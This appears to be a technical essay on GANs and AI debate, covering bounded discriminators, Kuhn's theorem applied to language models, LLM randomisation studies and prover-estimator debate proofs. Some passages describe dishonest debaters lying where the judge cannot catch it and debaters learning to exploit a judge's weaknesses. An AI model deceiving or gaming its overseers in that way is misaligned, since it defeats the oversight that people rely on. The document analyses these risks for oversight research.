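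The required width grows as n³/d, where n is the number of examples in the dataset and d is the number of input dimensions. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 60,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 70 billion hidden units and 2 × 10¹⁴ weights in the first layer, ignoring constants and logarithms. R3GAN has about 40 million weights in total.

The theorem also excludes ReLU units and requires curvature that the simple GAN payoff lacks. A GAN doesn't fit the theorem's form directly, because the theorem assumes that both networks take fixed examples as input, while a GAN's discriminator takes the generator's output, which changes during training.

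Both theories therefore support the view that larger networks make equilibrium easier to achieve, but both require networks far larger than those that work in practice. Dynamic stability, which Berard and colleagues saw in trained GANs, doesn't require extra size. It seems to explain the pairs that engineers train better, although it doesn't predict which pairs will be stable.

Neither theorem shows that the single pair Qiu and colleagues train can replace DUEL's mixed equilibrium. Gidel and colleagues' theorem covers ReLU networks that turn one random number into an output, so it doesn't apply to a model that writes text one token at a time.

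## Does the truth win at such an equilibrium?

Even when an equilibrium exists, the players may not behave at it as their designers wanted. In a GAN, the designers want a generator that has learned the data, and in a debate they want correct answers. Arora and colleagues show that a GAN can reach an approximate equilibrium in which the generator leaves out almost all of the data.

### What a bounded discriminator can detect

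The neural net distance between two distributions μ and ν is the largest difference in average score that any discriminator with p weights can produce between them:

d(μ, ν) = max over D of |average of D(x) over μ − average of D(x) over ν|

If μ is the distribution of the real data and ν is the distribution of the generator's output, this distance is the generator's loss when the discriminator plays its best reply. When the distance is near zero, no discriminator of that size can do much better than guessing.

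Suppose we draw m images once from any data distribution, however varied, and build a generator that only outputs these images, chosen at random. Arora and colleagues prove that its neural net distance from the data is almost certainly at most ε once m reaches about p/ε², up to constants and a logarithm. The proof reuses the sampling argument for mixtures, including its finite net of discriminators, with images in place of networks. A discriminator's average score over the m images estimates its average over all the data. For large enough m, the chance that this estimate is badly wrong for even one discriminator is at most about e^(−p).

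By the earlier sampling formula, a discriminator with a million 8-bit weights can, at ε = 0.1, fail to distinguish all possible photographs of faces from a fixed collection of 280 million. Showing it more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size. Checking for memorised training images doesn't help either, since those 280 million images may be fresh draws that aren't in the training set.

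This generator and a discriminator that always answers 1/2 form an approximate equilibrium. A generator that reproduces the data exactly forms another with the same discriminator. Both equilibria have the same payoff, so nobody can tell from the payoff which of the two generators came out of training.

### Would a stronger discriminator help?

The Wasserstein distance, which allows any scoring function whose slope is at most 1, does separate the two generators. Arora and colleagues take data from a normal distribution in many dimensions, scaled so that points lie about 1 from the centre. Unless the collection of stored points is astronomically large, almost every new point is at least 1.2 away from every stored one, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1.

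But this measure is too sensitive to use on samples. Two samples from the same distribution are also at least 1.1 apart, so a perfect generator would look as bad as one that had stored a few images. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, describe this as a dilemma: powerful discriminators overfit, and weak ones fail to detect missing variety.

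Bai and colleagues design the discriminator for a particular class of generators. Arora and colleagues showed that some distribution fools the discriminator, but the generator in training may be unable to produce that distribution. For example, if the generators can produce only normal distributions with bounded means and spreads, a discriminator with a single max(0, ·) unit is enough. The distance it measures is always at least a known fraction of the Wasserstein distance, so a generator that fools it must be close to the data. Bai and colleagues prove a similar result for generators that are invertible networks, using discriminators with one more layer. The paper acknowledges that real images probably don't come from an invertible network, and extends the approach to a broader class of generators that suits images better.

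For generators in general, making the discriminator larger may not be enough. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, make a standard assumption from cryptography: there is a simple pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Under this assumption, they construct small generators whose output is far from the data in Wasserstein distance, yet no discriminator of polynomial size can detect the difference, even if it is much larger than the generator. The result holds even when another generator could reproduce the data perfectly, so the same game can have both a right equilibrium and a wrong one.

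Chen and colleagues also built an example from a well-studied candidate function, and a discriminator trained in the usual way couldn't tell its output from random bits. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a cryptographic generator, so the result is better evidence about what winning the game proves than about what GANs typically learn.

### The birthday-paradox test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether trained GANs really lack variety by estimating how many distinct images a generator can produce. Even if there are hundreds of thousands, a much smaller sample is enough, because repeats become likely once the sample size is near the square root of the number of possibilities. For example, two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days, because 23 people make 253 pairs.

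The test draws a batch of s images from the generator. A program picks out the 20 most similar pairs, and a person checks them for near-duplicates. The test repeats this with new batches. If about half the batches contain a duplicate, the generator produces roughly s² distinct images.

| Generator | Batch size at which half or more contain a duplicate | Estimated distinct images | Images of that kind in the dataset |
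|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| Mixture of three DCGANs, faces | 400 | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1 million | 200,000 |
| Stacked GAN, frogs | 50 | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Stacked GAN, ships | 500 | 250,000 | 6,000 |

These estimates are slightly high. If all images are equally likely, a batch of 400 has an even chance of containing a duplicate when there are about 115,000 images, not 160,000. The program may also miss duplicates, which would raise the estimate further. On the other hand, a generator that produced one image 10% of the time and never repeated any other would usually show a duplicate within 20 images. Arora and Zhang point out that such uneven output would also be a failure. Because of cases like this, the test measures how often images repeat, and s² is an effective number of equally likely images.

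The duplicates didn't closely resemble any training image, so the generators hadn't simply memorised the data. Using three generators instead of one made no difference to the estimate. ALI, which trains a second network to recover the generator's random input from an image, did better. But Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017) prove in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* that this design can also come close to its best payoff with a limited set of images, while the second network recovers only noise.

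Arora and Zhang then trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. Variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, roughly as the theory suggests. But for a discriminator with a million weights, the formula gives 280 million images, more than a thousand times the estimate for DCGAN. Either far fewer images than the formula requires are enough to fool such a discriminator, or training never found the discriminators that would have detected the repeats. Bai and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because a well-trained discriminator can often tell a finished GAN's images from real ones. The birthday test shows that these GANs lacked variety, but it can't show that the discriminator's size was the reason.

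### What later work found

Later GANs cover more of the data. On the benchmark where R3GAN produced all 1,000 types of image, Huang and colleagues report 99 types for DCGAN and 940 for the later StyleGAN2. This test is much easier than matching the variety of human faces, because a GAN needs only one image of each type for a full score.

*PacGAN* (2017) reached all 1,000 types in every trial by having the discriminator judge several images together, so that it could detect when they were too alike. This added only 14,400 weights to a discriminator of 4.3 million. Another method, with a layer for comparing images and 48 million weights in all, trained unstably and found fewer types than the ordinary GAN. In this comparison, how the discriminator received the images mattered more than its size.

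The number of distinct faces a model can generate depends heavily on how different two faces must be to count as distinct. *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models* (2023) puts an upper bound on how many different people the StyleGAN family can depict. The bound is 1.43 million if a face-recognition system may mistake two people for the same person 0.1% of the time, and 562 if it may do so 10% of the time. Arora and Zhang's figures similarly depend on what a person accepts as a duplicate.

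Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step without a discriminator, also fail to reproduce the full variety of real images. In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) matched each generated image to the most similar real one and estimated what share of the real images would eventually be matched. No leading diffusion model captured more than 77% of the variety of its training data.

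In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) found that real test images were more varied than generated ones on every benchmark they tried. They trace part of the gap to the training data. Measured variety kept rising up to samples of 20,000 images, the most they could compute, so a finite training set probably understates the variety of its source. A model that matched its training set perfectly would have the same shortfall. Low variety in a GAN's output is therefore weak evidence that a bounded discriminator caused it.

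### From discriminators to judges

A person looking at images one at a time is in much the same position as the discriminator. Arora and colleagues suggest that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, images could look realistic to people even though the generator hasn't learned the distribution. In the birthday test, people found the repeats because a program had narrowed the roughly 80,000 pairs in a batch of 400 images down to 20. Debate similarly relies on a strong opponent to find the flaw, so that a weaker judge only has to recognise it.

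The judge in a debate is bounded, but the debaters have an equilibrium even if the judge is bad. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a debate as a zero-sum game in which each debater picks a strategy from a finite set, such as all language models of a given architecture and size. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that this game has a mixed equilibrium under any judge. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, both debaters write as much as they can at equilibrium. If the judge tosses a coin, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, honest or not.

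It is therefore not enough for a game to have an honest equilibrium, since there is one even when the judge tosses a coin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a stricter criterion, under which a protocol succeeds if the answering debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. The game of Anil and colleagues fails this criterion when the prover and verifier commit at the same time, because it also has an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover.

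A protocol can fail this criterion even if the judge never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a number x that is the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob picks a range to challenge, Alice divides it again, and so on until a single number is left, which the judge can check. Both debaters know from a quick test, Miller–Rabin, that x isn't prime, so they know one of Alice's claims is false. But Bob would have to factor x to find the false claim, and he can't do that if x is large enough. If he guesses, his chance of ending at a factor is about 2 in x.

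Alice could also win honestly by saying that x isn't prime and going through the steps of the quick test. Her payoff is almost identical either way, so both the lie and the truth belong to approximate equilibria. Similarly, the two generators earn the same payoff against a bounded discriminator. But here the judge checks the final number perfectly, and the weak point is Bob's ability to find the right number to check. Prover-estimator debate changes the protocol so that Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true.

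### Where the analogy breaks down

The result about p/ε² images concerns a whole collection. Every image from a generator with little variety may be flawless, and the lack of variety appears only when someone compares many of them. A debater's answer is right or wrong on its own, so we can't use the formula to work out how many false answers a judge of a given size would accept.

A discriminator is also a player, and training improves it whenever the generator finds a way to fool it. A human judge doesn't improve in this way, and neither does the frozen language model that judges the debates of Kenton and colleagues. If the judge has a consistent weakness, such as trusting confident statements, the debaters can learn to exploit it for as long as training lasts. Bob can learn to expose the trick, but he gains only if the judge accepts his explanation. The verifier in Kirchner and colleagues'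 experiments is closer to a discriminator because it is trained too.

Finally, a GAN's payoff includes the discriminator's average score on real images, so the discriminator gains nothing by giving every image a low score. Debate is intended for questions that have no comparable set of known correct answers, and its payoff comes entirely from the judge's verdict. Kirchner and colleagues could train their verifier on correct and incorrect solutions because they used school mathematics problems with known answers.

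## Is a single language model already a mixture?

In rock-paper-scissors and the circle game, players have to mix because each pure strategy does the same thing every time. A language model with fixed weights can vary its moves, because at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and the software that runs it draws one at random. A model that gives "rock", "paper" and "scissors" a probability of 1/3 each plays the equilibrium strategy with a single weight setting, so two such models are in equilibrium. Players would need to mix over several weight settings only if the software always picked the most likely token, because each model would then make the same move every time.

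A language model that samples is already a mixture in the sense of game theory. The software could draw the next token for every possible preceding text in advance, store the results in a list, and then follow the list without changing the probability of any output. One weight setting therefore amounts to a probability distribution over lists that fix every reply.

The classical theorems also need a convex strategy class. For any two models of a given size, every blend of their text distributions would have to be the output of some model of that size. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) shows that the functions computed by networks of a fixed size form a "highly non-convex" set, except possibly for a few unusual kinds of unit. Language models on real computers fail the condition because weights with finitely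 many bits give finitely many models, while any two different distributions have infinitely many blends. A model of the same size may still come close to a particular blend, and how close depends on what it must compute to do so.

### Kuhn's theorem

Suppose a player has two models, A and B, and tosses a fair coin before the game to decide which one plays. On each of two turns, the player writes one word, X or Y. At each turn, A writes X with probability 0.9 and B writes X with probability 0.1. This mixture writes X twice with probability ½ · 0.81 + ½ · 0.01 = 0.41.

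A single model that averages the components' probabilities at each turn does not reproduce this mixture. It writes X half the time at each turn, so it writes X twice with probability only 0.25.

| Text | Half-half mixture | Memoryless average |
|---|---|---|
| XX | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| XY | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| YX | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| YY | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Other probabilities don't help if the second word doesn't depend on the first. For XX and YY to be equally likely, the chances of X at the two turns must add up to 1, so XX and YY each have a probability of at most 0.25.

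A model that remembers its first word can match the mixture exactly. If the first word is X, it is nine times as likely to have come from A as from B, so A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of a second X is then 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, so the model writes X twice with probability 0.5 · 0.82 = 0.41, the same as the mixture.

The same method works for any number of components. Let w_k be the probability of drawing component k before the game, and let π_k(a | h) be the probability that component k writes a after the history h. One model matches the mixture if it uses

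probability of a after h = sum over k of w_k(h) · π_k(a | h)

w_k(h) = w_k · L_k(h) / [sum over j of w_j · L_j(h)]

Here L_k(h) is the product of the probabilities that component k gave to each of the player's own past moves, so components that gave those moves high probability gain weight. The opponent can't see which component was drawn, so its moves have the same probability whichever one it was, and they don't appear in the formula. When we multiply the probabilities for all the turns, each turn's denominator cancels the previous turn's numerator. This leaves the sum of w_k · L_k, with L_k taken over the whole game, which is the probability the mixture gives to the player's moves.

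The game theorist Harold Kuhn proved the general result in 1953. A player has perfect recall if it never forgets its past moves or anything it has learned. In a finite game, any mixed strategy of such a player has an equivalent turn-by-turn strategy (a "behavioural strategy"), meaning one that gives every outcome the same probability whatever the opponent does. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) includes the converse, that without perfect recall some mixed strategy has no turn-by-turn equivalent.

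A debate with a limited length and a finite vocabulary is a finite game, and a debater that rereads the whole transcript remembers its own moves. A single player that samples one token at a time can therefore exactly reproduce the behavior of any mixture of debaters. This result doesn't limit how large a network that player would need.

Within a single answer, each token is a move and the earlier tokens are the history. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose et al., 2026) uses the same calculation to turn a distribution over whole answers into next-token probabilities. Suppose a model must write a random whole number from 1 to 100, one digit at a time. Twelve of these numbers begin with 1, so the first digit should be 1 with probability 12%. After writing that 1, the model should stop with probability 1/12, because only one of the twelve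 numbers is 1 itself.

### Drawing a component in private

A player can also draw a component at random before the game and follow it to the end. The selector network described earlier does this for images, using one extra random number. A language model can make this draw in its reasoning if the opponent can't read that reasoning. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker and a defender each write a reasoning trace and then an answer, and only the answer reaches the opponent.

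Following one private index throughout the game gives the same distribution of moves as Kuhn's turn-by-turn strategy. A player that loses its private notes between turns can get the same distribution by drawing a new index each turn, using the updated weights w_k(h) as probabilities, and then drawing a word from the corresponding component, as the formula describes.

The index must be hidden from the opponent. Suppose the u-player, who wants a low payoff, mixes the components u_k. The payoffs it has to accept are:

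- hidden index: max over v of [sum over k of w_k · F(u_k, v)]
- visible index: sum over k of w_k · [max over v of F(u_k, v)]

When the opponent can see the index, it chooses a separate best reply to each component, so its payoff is at least as high as when the index is hidden. The player could then do just as well by always using its best component. In the circle game, the discriminator's payoff against the uniform mixture rises from 0 to 1/3 if it sees the index before choosing its bump.

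An opponent can soon infer a hidden index from what the model outputs. In the two-word example, an opponent who sees the first X can also work out that A is now 90% likely. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022), in *NeuPL*, observed this problem in running-with-scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players move around a map collecting items and see only the area in front of them. A mixture of "collect rock", "collect paper" and "collect scissors" would be safe in the ordinary game, but in this version a fourth strategy beat it by watching the opponent before committing to a counter. A good mixture for a long game therefore needs components that look alike until it is too late for the opponent to respond.

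In a debate where Bob reads Alice's argument before he replies, he can partly tell which component of her mixture she drew. If both had unlimited ability and every move were public, neither would need to mix, because each could work backwards from the end of the game to find a best move. But if Bob is a network of fixed size, he can't prepare the best reply to every argument. Mixing can help Alice against him because his one set of weights has to work against all the components of her mixture.

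Networks can also learn to use random numbers they receive as input. In *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) gave random inputs to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and trained them on tasks set by an adversary. Ordinary gradient descent found weights that used the randomness, and the resulting networks were more robust against "oblivious" adversaries, which must choose their attack without seeing the random draws.

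### What it costs to imitate a mixture

A network that follows Kuhn's formula has to compute what each component would write next and how well each one fits the past. The simplest design holds all the components side by side, like the larger networks described earlier, and runs them all at every step. A network that follows a private index needs to run only one component in each game, but it still has to store all of them.

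The index takes up almost no space, since 29 random bits are enough to pick one of 280 million components. The components take up almost all the space, as in the selector network, unless they can share weights. Two debaters with different tactics both need grammar, arithmetic and knowledge of the subject, and one network can store these once.

Kuhn's formula also requires the player's past moves to fit in its context window, the text a language model can read at once. Suppose the two-word game continues for 100 words and the model can read only the previous word. It then writes X with probability 0.82 after an X and 0.18 after a Y. The true mixture writes X about 90 times in half of its games and about 10 times in the other half. The model with the one-word window keeps drifting between the two components and usually writes X between 30 and 70 times. A longer window slows the drift, but in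 a long enough game the model still writes X about half the time.

Forgetting can remove the equilibrium. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde et al., 2024) describes a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter picks left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. The shot works only if the two choices match, and the goalkeeper must guess the side. If both players always choose at random, the shooter's payoff is 0. The shooter could raise it to 1 by always choosing the same side, but the goalkeeper would then dive that way. No pair of strategies that randomize separately at each choice is an equilibrium. An equilibrium does exist if the shooter can pick left twice in half of the games and right twice in the other half, but this requires some link between the two choices.

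Deciding whether an imperfect-recall game has an equilibrium is computationally hard in general. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives an algorithm that searches for equilibria in these games and can certify that none exists.

Tewolde and colleagues note that AI systems often forget by design, for instance when several copies of an agent act without knowing what the others did. Separate calls to a language model are like this, because a call has no information about earlier calls except what its prompt contains. A debater whose prompts leave out its early turns therefore has the same problem as the shooter. It can avoid the problem if it can pass itself a private note with the index, which is far shorter than the transcript.

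### How well do language models randomise?

In practice, most trained language models are poor at sampling from a distribution on request. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions, making 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten of the models failed on all 15.

An opponent can exploit this failure. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told three of Google's Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. An attacker facing a uniform patrol succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls, the models chose one server so rarely that an attacker who knew which one would succeed 96.6% of the time against one model and 99.9% against the other two.

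A mixed strategy requires choosing the right probabilities and then acting on them, and Foster (2026) separated these two skills in *Do Language Models Mix?*. Six models played a variant of matching pennies in which the row player wants to match the column player's choice. One of the row player's prizes for matching was k times the base prize, with k equal to 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, the row player chooses each row half the time whatever k is, because its probabilities must keep the column player indifferent. But all six models shifted towards the row with the larger prize. At k = 8 they chose that row in 95% to 99.7% of replies, and 96% of people had done the same in an earlier experiment.

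In many of the replies, the model worked out the correct equilibrium and then did not follow it. Foster read a sample of 68 replies, and in all of those from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the mixed strategy and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma wrote that it should be flipping a coin and went on, "But since I have to pick one". *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports the same gap between reasoning and action in matching pennies.

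An overall share near one half can also arise without randomness. At k = 2, Gemma 4 chose the first action listed in all 1,440 of its replies as the row player. The pooled share was still 50% because Foster varied the order of the list.

Foster then removed the game and told the models which probabilities to use, with nine targets from 1% to 99%. The errors below are averages in percentage points. The last column shows how often each model used an optional random-number tool in the matching-pennies game with the larger prize.

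| Model | Error without the tool | Error with the tool | Use of the tool in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | nearly always |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (at k = 8) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% |

Without the tool, the errors are about as large as those of a player that always picks the likelier option, which would miss by about 15 points on average. With the tool, they are close to the error expected from perfect random draws in samples of this size.

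The tool helped less in the game itself, because the models decided whether to use it. Foster used half of each model's replies to find the opponent's best move and the other half to measure what that move would earn. Against four of the models, the opponent earned 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium, even with the tool available. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

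The models behaved differently when they could see their own past choices. When the target was one half, five of the six models reached shares between 49% and 55%, but they switched actions between consecutive choices 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each action, whereas independent draws would produce about 12 such sequences in 48. An opponent who noticed the alternation could predict the next move. Kuhn's formula often requires the opposite adjustment, as in the two-word example, where one X raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.82. A model that habitually balances its past choices would imitate that mixture poorly, even if it could see the whole transcript.

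### Is this a limit of size or of training?

The evidence suggests that training makes language models worse at randomizing. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, when asked for a random digit, put 97% of the probability on two digits. The base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gave each of the ten digits between 5% and 14%. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) follows OLMo-2 through three stages of this later training. The model's average distance from the requested distribution, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, rose from 0.24 in the base version to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44. Both models kept the same number of weights throughout.

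The same seems to hold in games. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that training models to be helpful generally made them easier to beat at rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek. The opponent could query the model and counter its most likely move.

Baldelli and colleagues reversed some of the damage. They trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion weights, to match the correct next-token probabilities for 24 families of mathematical distributions. On 12 other families, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. Some models got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic. The improvement came from small changes to existing weights, which shows that models of this size can randomise much better than they normally do.

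Experimenters can also provide the randomness. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked for a uniform choice from a set. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion weights reliably turned the number into a correct choice by dividing the interval into equal parts. Letting the models run their own code was less reliable, because the environment seems to have reset its random-number generator to the same seed each time. An opponent who knew the seed could predict every draw, which would be as bad as a visible index.

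The game experiments above tested models as released, without training them against an opponent that punished predictable play. Such training might teach them to mix, or it might just keep changing which move they predictably choose. When Liu and colleagues trained a single network against itself at rock-paper-scissors, it cycled between strategies indefinitely, although one setting of its weights could have represented the equilibrium.

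### One network that holds several strategies

Researchers have also built networks that take a strategy's index as an extra input. Liu and colleagues' NeuPL method uses one network for a whole population of strategies. Its extra input describes the mixture of opponents that each strategy should beat, and all the strategies keep training together.

In running-with-scissors, eight strategies in one NeuPL network beat eight separately trained ones, even when the separate strategies had twice as many training steps. Sharing weights also made learning easier. A new network trained from scratch never learned to beat the strongest mixtures, but one that started with part of NeuPL's weights did.

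The number of distinct strategies levelled off at about 12, even when the experimenters allowed more. Liu and colleagues suspect that it became too hard to find new strategies that beat the existing ones. The network's capacity could also have been the limit, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

In a follow-up, *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) trained one network to reply to any mixture of the strategies it held. In a game where the researchers could compute the best replies, the network's replies came close to them. To reply well to a mixture, a player has to infer from the opponent's moves which component it is facing. This is the same calculation as the weights in Kuhn's formula, but done by the mixture's opponent.

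*Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also found that one network with an extra input could perform competitively with a set of separately trained ones. The networks solved optimisation problems, trading off solution quality against variety, and didn't play each other, so this is evidence only about whether one network can store the behaviour of several.

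AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, uses both an index and a population. Gidel and colleagues describe how it receives an extra input that specifies, for example, which buildings to construct first, drawn from a distribution based on expert human games. Its developers still trained it in a league of nearly a thousand agents, so giving one network an index didn't remove the need for a large population during training.

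In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) worked in the other direction and looked for the index inside an existing mixture. They first trained models on problems such as sorting and addition, with worked solutions that used several methods, so that each model mixed the methods when it answered. They then tried to split each model, within one network, into a part that draws a hidden variable and a part that writes the solution given that variable.

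Standard training methods left the variable unused, since the model could already produce the whole mixture one token at a time without it. Altabaa and Lafferty had to train the variable to predict the tokens about which the original model was most uncertain, which tend to be where the solution methods diverge. The variable then corresponded to the solution method, and reusing its value on a different problem of the same kind usually produced the same method. The overall distribution of answers stayed about the same. At least on these artificial tasks, one network of fixed size held a mixture of several strategies and could produce it with or without the variable as an index.

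## What do the theorems on debate and proof assume about the players' size?

Each guarantee about debate holds against a particular set of opponents, which varies between theorems. Some theorems let both players compute anything. Others limit only the honest players, or let one player compute far more than the other. None assumes two networks with the same number of weights, but several cover that case under extra conditions.

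### Debaters with unlimited computing power

In their first analysis of debate, in 2018, Irving and colleagues assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. This assumption helps Bob most, because he has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. In the example where Alice claims that a huge number is prime, he would have to factor it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) makes the same assumption and lists the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

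Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, limits the honest players instead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version with cross-examination. A prover claims that a randomised computation outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3, then goes through the computation stating the probability of each next bit. The cross-examiner can stop at any bit and dispute it, and the verifier then settles only that dispute. If the cross-examiner never objects, the prover wins.

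*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points out that this protocol's guarantees have to hold against cheaters with unlimited computing power. Those cheaters include networks of every size, so size matters only for the honest players, who must be able to carry out the protocol. In exchange, the prover has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The paper's own definitions instead limit the cheaters' time and queries, so its error rates depend on how much a cheater can compute.

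### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to avoid both costs. Alice doesn't write out the whole argument, and Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws an answer at random with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
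2. Alice bets that Bob's latest probability is too high or too low, or makes no bet. She then splits the claim into q smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the smaller claims. The protocol draws a set of answers from them and works out what these answers imply for the larger claim.
4. Alice wins or loses the difference between this implied result and Bob's earlier probability, depending on whether she bet in the right direction. She profits on average when Bob's estimates for the parts don't fit his estimate for the whole.
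5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat. After d rounds, a human judges the last claim, and Alice's final bet pays out on the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability.

In the primality example, suppose Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which, so he gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't find the false one either, so the claim she picks is almost certainly true, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. After the next split, it is off by 0.01. Alice can't earn much from errors this small.

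The protocol works well only for arguments whose conclusions aren't too sensitive to errors in their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·e whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most e. If a claim needs all q smaller claims to be true, one wrong answer, placed at random, can make the conclusion wrong every time. Each smaller answer is then wrong with probability only 1/q, so ρ = q, the largest value possible for q smaller claims. If a claim rests on the majority of studies in a field and two thirds of them support it, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

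An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses the unconditional probability that each answer is wrong.

Stability stops a dishonest Bob, because he can hide an error of size e about a claim only by making an error of at least e/ρ about one of its parts. The bets grow by a factor of ρ each round, so just as much is at stake with the smaller error. If he keeps passing the error down to smaller parts, the human judge exposes it at the end.

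### What the two theorems guarantee

The main theorem, 6.1, has two halves:

- **Completeness.** Suppose some Alice in her class can correctly answer every claim that comes up, and her splits are ρ-stable. She can then earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against every Bob, however large.
- **Soundness.** For every Alice in her class, some Bob holds her average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly. This Bob is a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates, and each gate may call Alice's strategy. Its size is O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), where n is the length of the question in bits.

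Alice's class can be any set of functions, including all networks of a given size. Bob's class depends on hers.

Theorem 6.2 applies this to equilibria in which Alice leads. Let η = ε/ρ^(d+1). If Alice is wrong on a fraction γ of the questions, Bob can limit her payoff to (1 − γ + ε)/ρ^(d+1), while an honest Alice would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1). She therefore does better by being honest if γ is much larger than ε. An approximate equilibrium can leave small gains available, and after accounting for them, the theorem shows that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every such equilibrium.

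The conditions are demanding. With d = 3, ρ = 4 and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers only if Alice can answer every claim on all but 1 in 25,600 questions and her splits are stable just as often. An honest Alice earns only 1/256 per debate on average.

### How large Bob has to be

With q = 2, d = 3, ρ = 4 and ε = 0.01, η is about 0.000039 and Bob's circuit has about 7.5 × 10¹¹ · n gates, ignoring the constant in the big-O bound. For a 1,000-bit question, that is about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ gates, each of which may be a call to Alice.

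Since ρ never exceeds q, splitting a claim into two parts needs at most ρ = 2, which reduces the circuit size to 2.9 × 10⁹ · n. Splitting it into more parts makes the circuit much larger, because Bob has to give a probability for each of the 2^q possible combinations of answers.

| Split | ρ | Bob's circuit, divided by n | Final claims in the whole argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two claims that must both be true | 2 | 2.9 × 10⁹ | 8 |
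| Two claims, with ρ set higher than necessary | 4 | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 8 |
| Majority of nine claims, six of them true | 3 | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ | 729 |
| Majority of 99 claims, 66 of them true | 4 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰¹ | 970,299 |

All four rows use d = 3 and ε = 0.01. In each, working through the whole argument would take far fewer steps than Bob's circuit does. The protocol saves steps only for much longer arguments, and only if ρ is smaller than the square root of q, because Bob's circuit grows with ρ^(2d) and the whole argument with q^d.

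Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's. This holds in complexity theory, where a polynomial multiple counts as comparable, but not for two networks of the same size.

### What Bob's circuit has to store

The proof shows that calling Alice any number of times is not enough for a model with her number of weights to play this Bob.

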